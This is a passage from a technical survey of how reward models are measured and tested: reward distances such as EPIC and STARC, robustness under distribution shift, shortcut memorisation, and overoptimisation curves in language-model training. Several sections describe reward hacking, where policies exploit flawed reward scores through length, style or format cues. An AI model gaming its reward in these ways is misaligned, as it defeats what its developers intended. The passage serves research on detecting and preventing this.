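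In this example EPIC's result seems more useful, because few people would care about a loss of 0.01 in 1.8. But a reward can also be large for reasons that the policy cannot influence. Suppose a delivery robot's reward depends mostly on the weather and only slightly on its driving. An R̂ that scores the weather correctly but reverses the reward for driving would correlate strongly with R, so its EPIC distance from R would be small. STARC's standard form removes the effect of the weather, because the robot's actions do not change it. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should be measured against the attainable range, because the scale of R is arbitrary and the absolute size of a loss therefore has no meaning on its own.

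EPIC is also not complete. On the slippery grid, the two rewards rank all policies the same way, but their EPIC distance is positive because they differ by S′-redistribution. The positive distance is useful if the slipping may later stop, because the two rewards would then rank policies differently. Their STARC distance on the slippery grid is zero, so a developer who expects the dynamics to change has to recompute it for the new environment. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because in some environments the agent's choices make no difference. However, Skalse and colleagues prove that some pairs of rewards with a positive EPIC distance rank policies the same way under any dynamics.

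DARD has a related fault in that its last term can still include impossible transitions, because S″ can follow s′ but may not be able to follow S′. Skalse and colleagues construct an environment in which three states always follow each other in a cycle. Two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions have a positive DARD distance there, although all policies earn the same under both.

### How well the distances predict regret

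Skalse and colleagues compared the methods in randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. They computed distances for 49,152 pairs of random rewards and measured regret between the optimal policies of each pair.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with L2 norms | 0.856 |
| STARC with L1 norms | 0.873 |

The test covered 223 measures, with different combinations of standard form, size and distance. STARC's standard form beat EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations where both appeared. EPIC's standard form did far worse with norms based on the single largest entry, where its correlation with regret was only 0.052. Even the correlation of 0.873 leaves about a quarter of the variance in regret unexplained. The test also used random rewards rather than learned ones, and the errors in learned rewards depend on the training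 data.

These environments are small enough for exact calculation. In larger ones, a neural network has to estimate V_π, and Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this can take about as much computation as the policy training that the distance is meant to replace. Sampling noise can also distort the estimated distance. In Reacher, which has continuous states, Skalse and colleagues estimated the STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it. The estimate was about 0.90 although the real distance is 0, so an estimate that high in this setting could come from a perfect reward. For the negative of the true reward, the estimate was 1.71 and the real distance is 2. A reward with a second, less valuable target came out at 1.26 and a random reward at 1.38, so the order was right. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise raised the estimates because the calculation sums absolute values,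 so positive and negative errors do not cancel.

Recent robotics work has used EPIC where a simulator supplies the true reward. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a reward model on video by minimising its EPIC distance to a target. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced the EPIC distance between vision-language reward models and the true reward in every environment it tested.

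*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes reward code for a robot, trains policies on it and revises it over several rounds. On ten manipulation tasks, the systems' rewards had average distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But among the rewards that the systems kept, distance hardly predicted the benchmark score, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and +0.08 on four movement tasks.

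This does not contradict EPIC's theorem, which guarantees almost nothing at distances of 0.2. The coverage distribution also came from competent policies, and similarly narrow coverage hid the fault in the Mirage reward. EPIC ignores shaping by design, but shaping can determine how much a policy learns in a limited number of training steps. The benchmark's reward may also be a poor stand-in for R. In separate humanoid tasks, scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well on the reference reward as the best learned policies.

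### Rewards for language models

When a chatbot answers only one prompt, there is no later state, so STARC's standard form is the reward of a response minus the average reward of π's responses to the same prompt. A developer needs neither a model of the dynamics nor a value function to compute it.

The average has to be taken separately for each prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that comparisons leave each prompt's shift undetermined, so differences between prompts can account for almost any share of the variation in R̂. Suppose R varies only within prompts, with a standard deviation of 1, and R̂ equals R plus a random shift for each prompt, with a standard deviation of 2. R̂ ranks the answers to each prompt perfectly, but the Pearson distance over all prompts together is about 0.53, compared with 0.71 for an unrelated reward.

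The harder problem is that nobody can compute a distance to an unknown R. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends these metrics for datasets that contain the true rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a stand-in for R, which for a chatbot could be a gold reward model. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from R̂ to R is at most the distance from R̂ to the gold model plus the distance from the gold model to R, but the second of these is also unknown.

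Coverage is also hard to achieve. Nearly all possible strings of words are gibberish, so with a uniform D the distance would mostly compare arbitrary scores. If D comes from the base policy, the responses are realistic, but K can be extremely large, as other density ratios can be for long responses.

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified STARC distance on language models with 135 to 410 million parameters. A toxicity classifier served as the known reward. The researchers trained models to avoid toxic text, then tried to recover the reward from the models' outputs before and after training. Their distance subtracts one average over all outputs instead of one per prompt, so harmless shifts in reward from prompt to prompt can increase the distance.

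They report that their new method, which gives extra weight to pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties, is better on every measure, but their results for the 410-million-parameter model contradict this. The version that best separated toxic from harmless text had a larger STARC distance than the corresponding standard method (0.82 versus 0.71). Another version had the smallest distance, 0.63, but separated the texts less well. When they retrained a model on recovered rewards, the new method reduced toxic outputs to about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard method and 4% for the classifier itself. They retrained with only one reward of each kind, which is too few to tell whether a smaller distance leads to a better policy.

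When nothing can stand in for R, Gleave and colleagues propose measuring the distances between reward models trained with different methods or data. If many of the models lie close together, they are more likely to be right. This comparison could expose errors caused by a small dataset or an unlucky training run, but not a bias that all the annotators share, because every model would learn it and the distances would stay small.

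## Testing and training reward models under distribution shift

Developers who cannot measure the distance between R̂ and R can still test R̂ on labelled comparisons that differ from its training data. They can use prompts from a new domain, responses from unfamiliar models, or rewordings that preserve a response's meaning and so should hardly change its score. Policy training also changes the responses that R̂ must score, but it pushes the policy towards those that R̂ overrates, whereas new domains and rewordings arise without regard to R̂'s errors. A reward model that is accurate on unfamiliar text can therefore still fail during policy training.

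### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of changing prompts and changing responses in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a small reward model that scores English summaries and translated the source texts (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives the model's accuracy and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and the share of comparisons it gets right.

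| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy over three times as much as translating the source texts, and left the model more overconfident. When LeVine and colleagues instead inserted, deleted or replaced random words in the summaries, accuracy fell before confidence did. The model was most overconfident about mildly damaged summaries, and its confidence matched its accuracy again only when the summaries were close to nonsense, by which point the original labels may no longer have been right. Completely random source texts reduced accuracy less than expected, which suggests that the model judged summaries largely without using the source texts.

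Later work with larger models also found that unfamiliar responses reduce a reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts do. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons of responses from 17 language models, labeled by a gold reward model. They tested the reward models on new prompts, with responses from the same 17 models and from four others. For a standard reward model, the rank correlation with the gold scores was 0.705 on responses from the original models and 0.587 on responses from the other four. Ignoring ties, this means it ordered about 85% of pairs correctly in the first case and 79% in the second.

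This is bad news for policy training, which usually draws on a fixed set of prompts but keeps changing the responses.

### Moving between preference datasets

Two datasets meant to measure helpfulness can differ in their prompts, response styles and annotator instructions. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models transfer between such datasets when the labels come from a weaker model. The weaker model stands in for future human supervisors who cannot fully judge the outputs of the systems they oversee.

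One experiment used three datasets on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. For each dataset, a reward model with one to two billion parameters trained on half of the data and labeled the other half, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on those labels. The larger model was then tested on the same dataset and, with no further training, on the other two in its category.

With standard training, the larger model outperformed the smaller one that had labelled its data in 9 of 12 tests on the original dataset and in 22 of 24 tests on other datasets. But this is not a demanding comparison, because the change of dataset affected the smaller model too. Le and colleagues also found that the larger model fell short of a model of the same size trained on correct labels, by an average of 1.0 percentage point on the original dataset and 6.4 points on other datasets. Only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points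 came from the weak labels. The other 5.2 remained even when the source dataset's labels were correct.

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning replaces general features of the pretrained model with features specific to one dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and adds a penalty to the loss:

preference loss + λ · (mean squared difference between the two models' hidden states).

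Hidden states are the internal activations that a model computes for each token. The penalty applies only to response tokens and, in the main version, only to the last layer. The table shows the results for a Llama model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, as percentage-point gains over the smaller model. L2-SP, an older method, penalises changes in the weights instead of the hidden states.

| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
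|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| L2-SP | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| ANCHOR | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

On average across all the experiments, ANCHOR cut the shortfall on other datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points. This is within 0.2 points of the shortfall for a model trained on the source dataset's correct labels, so ANCHOR removed most of the loss from weak labels but little of the loss from changing datasets. In one transfer, a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR did 2.6 points worse on Anthropic Helpful than the small model that had labelled its data, and changing the strength or location of the penalty did not fix this. The datasets differ in several ways, so the experiments cannot show which difference causes the loss.

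### Rewording that should not change the ranking

A test can also keep the content of a comparison and change only its form. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 such changes to RewardBench, a widely used set of comparisons in which one response is known to be better. Some imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. Others are more artificial, such as putting quotation marks around the prompt and both responses, or adding the comment "# bad" to each line of both responses when they are code. Quotation marks may reasonably lower the score of any response, so *reWordBench* checks whether the ranking stays the same and allows the scores to change.

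All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy, and some changes pushed models below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. That model had evidently learned to use the format as a clue, which raised its score on the original benchmark.

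Among the seven of the ten reward models that output a score directly, the one that ranked first on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who picks the top model from a leaderboard may therefore be picking the one best suited to the benchmark's format.

### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, investigated where such clues come from. For each of two human preference datasets, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that 20 models trained on any given comparison and the other 5 did not. They defined memorisation as the average probability that the 20 models gave the human's choice, minus the average probability that the other 5 gave it. A comparison scores high if models predict the human's choice only after training on that comparison.

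They then predicted these scores from 84 properties of the responses, plus information about the users and the language models that wrote them. In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, which model had written each response was one of the strongest predictors. The reward models favoured the styles of certain language models on unseen comparisons, and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a response from a less popular one. In the other dataset, both responses always came from the same language model, so the reward models couldn't use this difference. There, they memorised comparisons from users with less formal education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English proficiency or choice of topics that would explain the result.

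A reward model that relies on shortcuts can still score well on a held-out test from the same dataset. Suppose people prefer chatbot A's responses to chatbot B's 70% of the time. A reward model that only recognises A's style will rank 70% of held-out comparisons between the two correctly. When both responses come from B, it can only guess. A policy trained on this reward can raise its score by imitating A's style without giving better answers.

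Length and compliance had a similar effect. Reward models tended to score responses higher if they were longer and more complex or did what the user asked, then memorised exceptions, such as comparisons where a one-word answer or a refusal was preferred. On new comparisons, they applied the general rule even where an exception was needed. An optimiser can exploit this by making every answer longer.

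The reward models also fitted comparisons with a large difference in human ratings especially closely, but this did not carry over to similar comparisons outside the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a misuse of the model's capacity, since the subtle cases are the ones worth memorising. They suggest that the cause is the Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap between two scores grows, even after the ranking is correct. In PRISM, the training objective used the rating difference directly, which may explain part of the effect, but the same pattern appeared in the other dataset, where the objective did not use the rating difference.

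These findings are correlational, and the main experiments used models with only one billion parameters. A more limited replication with a larger model gave similar results. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on groups of users or language models that do not appear in the training data.

### Restraining the scores

Hong and colleagues trace poor performance on unseen responses to the same property of the Bradley–Terry loss. A reward model computes its score as

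R̂(x,y) = W·h(x,y) = ‖W‖ · ‖h(x,y)‖ · cos ψ,

where h(x,y) is the final hidden state, W holds the weights of the scalar head and ψ is the angle between them. In their experiments the length of W stayed close to its initial value of 1, so the gap between scores had to widen through the hidden states. The difference between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses became longer on average during training, and its length varied more. Hong and colleagues argue that this spread makes scores unreliable on new text, because a response can score high just by producing a long hidden state.

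Their remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), which adds a penalty to the usual loss:

λ · (average of all the rewards in the batch)².

The penalty's gradient with respect to each reward depends only on the batch average, so it is the same for every response. A batch with rewards of 10 and −10, for example, incurs no penalty. The formula therefore does not support their claim that the penalty pulls each extreme reward back in proportion to its size.

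The penalty does restrain the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt. If m is the average of the two rewards in a pair, then over random batches of b pairs the expected penalty is

λ · [ (mean of m)² + (variance of m)/b ].

BSR therefore discourages the model from giving both responses to one prompt very high scores and both responses to another very low ones. It does not directly limit the gap within a pair, which the Bradley–Terry loss enlarges. The lengths of the hidden states still varied less with BSR. Its reward models also agreed best with the gold model in all four test conditions, which combined old and new prompts with old and new response models.

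On RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates easy comparisons from ones with subtle differences, BSR traded one kind of accuracy for another:

| Penalty weight λ | Hard comparisons | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Hong and colleagues used the middle setting to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark that corrects for length, was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for a policy trained on a standard reward model. The 7% gain the paper reports is relative; the absolute gain is 0.6 percentage points. Average response length fell 39%, from 2,180 to 1,337, which suggests that BSR weakened the preference for long answers.

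### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues use paraphrases to make scores less sensitive to wording. They start from responses with human ratings s, have a language model write a paraphrase ỹ of each response y, and minimise the average of

(R̂(x,y) − s)² + α · (R̂(x,y) − R̂(x,ỹ))².

With a linear reward θ·φ, the second term equals α times the square of θ·(φ(x,y) − φ(x,ỹ)), so minimizing it makes the reward less sensitive to the feature changes that paraphrasing causes. This helps most with features that rarely differ between the rated responses, because the ratings alone provide little information about their weights. The method needs no extra human labels, but it assumes that the paraphrase is as good as the original.

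The table gives RewardBench accuracy before and after the changes in reWordBench for a standard reward model and one trained with α = 10.

| Category | Standard, original | Standard, changed | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
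| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

In the hard chat category, the changes lowered the standard model's accuracy by 16.6 points and the paraphrase-trained model's by 8.7. About half of this difference comes from the paraphrase-trained model's higher accuracy on the changed comparisons, and the rest from its lower accuracy on the original ones. In the safety category, the paraphrase-trained model had a smaller drop but was less accurate both before and after the changes, so a smaller drop alone does not show that a reward model has improved. Wu and colleagues attribute the safety result to training data that contained no safety examples.

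Accuracy held up better on paraphrases. It also held up better under typos, odd formatting and distracting text, none of which the model had trained on. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the original ratings helped less in every category.

Wu and colleagues then used each reward model for best-of-n selection with n = 64. The responses chosen by the paraphrase-trained model won up to 59% of comparisons with those chosen by the standard one. The judge was the same Llama model that had written the paraphrases, so the result could partly reflect the judge and the paraphrase-trained model favoring similar wording.

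### Keeping the score dependent on the prompt

A reward model's score should depend on the question being answered but not on the wording of the response. In many comparisons, one response is better whatever the prompt, for example because the other is garbled. The model can rank these correctly from the responses alone, so training on them does little to make it use the prompt. *DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that such data lower accuracy. They may also explain why random source texts did so little damage in the experiment by LeVine and colleagues.

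Distribution-Aware Reward Modeling (DARM) adds a term that encourages high conditional mutual information between the prompt and the score, which is how much the prompt reveals about the score once the response is fixed. For example, the response "Paris" could follow either of two equally likely prompts, one asking for the capital of France and the other for the capital of Spain. The conditional mutual information is zero if R̂ gives "Paris" the same score for both prompts, and one bit, the maximum for two equally likely prompts, if the scores differ.

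The comparisons still have to determine which prompt gets the higher score, because the term cannot. A model that gave the higher score to "Paris" as the capital of Spain would have the same conditional mutual information. Liu and colleagues report higher accuracy than strong baselines on familiar and unfamiliar data, and better policies after reinforcement learning.

### Refitting as the policy moves

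Each of these methods fits the reward model once, before the policy changes. This is a problem when R̂ cannot represent R exactly. Suppose answers improve with length up to 500 words and then get worse, but R̂ must be a linear function of length. If the base policy writes between 100 and 300 words, the best-fitting line rises, and a policy trained on it will write ever longer answers. A line fitted to answers of around 800 words would fall. More comparisons of short answers would not reveal the decline, because the rising line is the best fit to them.

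Ackermann and colleagues refit R̂ for the current policy π without collecting new labels. They multiply the loss on each comparison by an importance weight,

w = [ π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x) ] / [ π0(y₁|x) · π0(y₂|x) ],

which is how much more likely the current policy is to produce that pair than the base policy was. With enough data, the weighted average over the old comparisons equals the average over comparisons from the current policy. In the length example, the few long answers in the data would count for more and the fitted line would turn downwards.

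With weighted comparisons, the error bound covers response pairs from the current policy instead of the base policy. It equals the earlier bound for a neural reward model multiplied by W, the largest possible weight. If training makes both responses in a pair ten times as likely, that pair's weight is 100. The bound usually shrinks as 1/√M, where M is the number of comparisons, so with W = 100 it needs 10,000 times as many comparisons to reach the same value as without weights.

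The average case is less extreme, but weighting can still greatly reduce the effective number of comparisons. A standard approximation for this number is M/(1 + χ²)², where χ² measures how far the policy has moved and the square accounts for the two responses in each pair. In the earlier example of a response that rises from one in a thousand to one in ten, χ² is 9.8, so 10,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 86. Weighting also can't supply information about responses that never appear in the data.

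Ackermann and colleagues reduce this variance by raising each weight to the power 0.001. A pair that is a million times as likely under the current policy gets a weight of only 1.014, so the refit is nearly unweighted. They refit the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, and each time use the latest policy as the reference for the KL penalty.

On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, three rounds of this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, with a gold reward model as judge. On a chatbot task, the gains were 3 to 4 percentage points for two small models. With another language model as both annotator and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

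Most of the improvement may come from changing the reference policy. In a separate set of single runs, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing the reference without refitting the reward model raised this to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Weakening the original KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method. A refit with equal weights would isolate the effect of the weighting.

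R2M, a related method, updates the reward model using the policy's hidden states. These states change as the policy trains, so they can carry information about the shift that is missing from the text of a response. However, they contain no new human judgements, so new labels are still needed to find out that people dislike a kind of answer that was absent from the original comparisons.

### What a test score predicts about the policy

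Developers run these tests to find a reward model that will produce a good policy, but benchmark accuracy only partly predicts this. Hong and colleagues cite a finding from RM-Bench that accuracy on hard comparisons correlated most strongly with the trained policy's performance, while accuracy on easy comparisons had almost no correlation with it. By that standard, BSR makes a good trade even though overall accuracy does not change.

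RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench that Malik and colleagues released in 2025, uses new prompts to avoid overlap with common training and test data. Verhoeven and colleagues note that reward models did markedly worse once the benchmark excluded prompts similar to those in fine-tuning data. Malik and colleagues also found that benchmark accuracy predicted the quality of best-of-n sampling well, but predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. A high-scoring reward model could still produce a poor policy if the two came from different base models.

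One reason for the difference is that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on their size. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that training can be slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if its scores vary little across the current policy's responses.

A simple policy illustrates why. Suppose it has one adjustable number z_y, called a logit, for each response y, and gives each response a probability proportional to exp(z_y). Without a KL penalty, the gradient of the expected learned reward is

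∂J(π,R̂)/∂z_y = π(y) · ( R̂(y) − J(π,R̂) ).

Besides a response's probability, its effect on the update depends on how far its score is from the average. Squaring these terms and adding them up gives

Σ π(y)² · ( R̂(y) − J(π,R̂) )² ≤ Σ π(y) · ( R̂(y) − J(π,R̂) )² = variance of R̂ under π,

because π(y)² is never larger than π(y). The length of the gradient is therefore at most the standard deviation of the scores. If the policy almost always gives responses with nearly equal scores, the gradient is close to zero, however well R̂ ranks them.

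Suppose this policy gives a bad response A 90% of the time, a decent response B 9.9% of the time and an excellent response C 0.1% of the time. Their intended rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The table compares a learned reward that ranks all three correctly with one that ranks B above C.

| | Accurate reward | Less accurate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for A, B, C | 0, 0.01, 1 | 0, 1, 0.9 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
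| Standard deviation under the policy | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Initial rate at which intended reward rises | 1 | 68 |
| Intended reward of best-of-n at n = 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Intended reward after unlimited training | 1 | 0.50 |

The fourth row shows how fast each reward improves the policy at the start of training, with the accurate reward's rate set to 1. The less accurate reward improves the policy 68 times as fast because it clearly separates B from A, the two responses the policy gives most often. The accurate reward barely distinguishes them and gives a high score only to a response that appears once in a thousand draws.

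Multiplying all the scores by a constant would speed up training, and some algorithms rescale rewards automatically. But even if both rewards were scaled to the same standard deviation, training on the less accurate one would still be about seven times as fast at the start. Much of the accurate reward's variance comes from C, which is too rare to affect the gradient much.

The same reward model can therefore work well for one policy and badly for another. If a policy already gave C 30% of the time, the accurate reward would no longer have this problem. Because training speed depends on the policy, no benchmark with fixed responses can fully predict it. Developers can estimate the spread of rewards without human labels by sampling several responses per prompt from their own policy and scoring them with R̂. A large spread does not prove that the reward model is good, because a reward that strongly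 favours bad answers also has a large spread.

Accuracy still matters because fast learning helps only if it leads to a good response. The less accurate reward in the table leads the policy to B and keeps it there, so a developer who trains for long enough loses half of the attainable reward. Shang and colleagues' theorem on errors that speed up learning has a similar limit, since an error that helps a policy leave a mediocre response does harm if it also determines where the policy ends up.

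Accuracy matters most when a reward model is used only for ranking, as in best-of-n, filtering training data and choosing between finished responses. Even then, the ranking has to be right among the highest-scoring responses. A benchmark that mostly pairs good answers with obviously bad ones does little to test this.

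## How the intended reward changes as optimisation continues

Fully optimising a flawed R̂ can ruin a policy, but partial optimisation often improves it. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally likely responses, 900 have an intended reward of 0.5, 99 have 0.9 and one has 0, but R̂ gives that last response a score of 1. With a KL penalty, a developer can stop anywhere between the base policy and a policy that always gives that response.

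### The example at different penalties

The optimal policy under the penalty is proportional to π0·exp(R̂/β), so at β = 0.1 a response with a score of 0.5 has a weight of e⁵, or about 148. Multiplying each weight by the number of responses that have it, then dividing by the total of about 958,000, gives the probabilities.

| Intended reward | Responses | Weight of each | Total weight | Probability | Contribution to J(π,R) |
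|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 900 | 148 | 133,572 | 13.9% | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 8,103 | 802,205 | 83.8% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 22,026 | 22,026 | 2.3% | 0 |

The intended reward is therefore 0.82, up from 0.54. The KL divergence is the average score divided by β, minus the logarithm of the average weight. Here that is 0.8465/0.1 − log(957.8), or about 1.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Repeating the calculation at smaller β gives the rest of the curve.

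| β | KL in nats | Learned reward | Intended reward | Probability of the worthless response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 6.9% |
| 0.02 | 4.4 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 6.9 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 99.6% |

The intended reward peaks at 0.85 when β is about 0.07 and then collapses, while the learned reward rises throughout. A developer who could see only the learned reward would see no sign of the collapse.

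As 1/β increases, the intended reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of R and R̂ under the current policy. The two rewards have a correlation of 0.97 under the base policy. At β = 0.02, the policy almost never produces the mediocre responses, and the correlation among the remaining responses is −1. A correlation measured on the base policy's responses is therefore weak evidence of how the intended reward will change later in optimisation.

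The worthless response becomes more likely than the 99 good ones together when β falls below 0.1/log 99, or about 0.022, where 0.1 is the gap in score and 99 is the ratio of the base probabilities. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three outputs. The best has a base probability of 49% and a score of 0.62, and the worst has a base probability of 2% and a score of 0.64. The gap in score is only 0.02, so the crossover comes at a β of about 0.006. Because the crossover depends on the gap, no value of β is safe for every reward model.

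### Other shapes of the curve

A learned reward can be imperfect without causing the intended reward to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error does no harm under best-of-n sampling.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible shapes: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and an immediate decline. They state a theorem that for best-of-n and similar methods, the intended reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. In the example above, best-of-n has an intended reward of

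0.9·0.999ⁿ − 0.4·0.9ⁿ,

which rises to 0.86 at n = 37 and then falls towards zero.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose one response in a million scores even higher than the worthless one and has an intended reward of 1. The intended reward then peaks near n = 37, drops below 0.01 at n = 7,000 and recovers to 0.63 at n = 1 million, so it changes direction twice as n grows. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the intended reward changes direction at most once as the score rises. Without that condition, a developer cannot be sure that a fall or rise in the intended reward will continue.

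### The founding experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first systematic measurements of these curves in language models. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and held out the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

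They measured distance from the base policy as d = √KL and set the base policy's gold score to zero. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d).

Gao and colleagues fitted the positive coefficients a and b (α and β in their notation) separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first and b sets how strongly it bends downwards. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base policy's score at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to the base policy's score at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

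The best-of-n formula also predicted results beyond the data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the new scores followed the curve. The reinforcement learning formula has a known fault near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

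Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Some changes to a policy can increase the KL divergence without affecting the reward. A KL limit tuned for one method therefore doesn't carry over to the other. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but its gold score at that divergence did not improve. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, much like stopping the run early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

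The reinforcement learning formula can also be used to estimate how much fresh labels help. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is b·d·log k higher than in a single round. Ten rounds would add about 2.3·b·d. The gain can't keep growing indefinitely as the rounds get shorter, because the formula breaks down at small distances.

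These experiments capture only the gap between a proxy and a gold model, not any bias that the gold model learned from its annotators.

### Without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to read

R̂(x,y) = β·log( π(y|x)/π0(y|x) ) + a constant for each prompt.

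Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the constant and leaves a loss that depends only on the policy, so the policy also serves as the reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation still occurs when there is no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of the penalty coefficient β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human ones. As the policies moved further from the base policy, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

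The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, and the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning and a quadratic in d both fitted the win rates well, so these data aren't enough to establish the logarithmic form. Rafailov and colleagues also found no clear relationship, among models of the same size, between how accurately a policy's implied reward ranked comparisons and the quality of its summaries.

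### What the amount of data allows

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons M. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Every possible response has an intended reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is a suitable answer with probability p. The base policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns μ on average. Let K be the largest KL divergence the policy may have from the base policy. Then no method of using M comparisons can gain more than

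σ·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first uses an inequality from information theory: for any quantity f, its average under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from another distribution plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under that other one. Aouad and colleagues set f to t·(R − μ), where t is any positive number. For a normal reward under the base policy, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so

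gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

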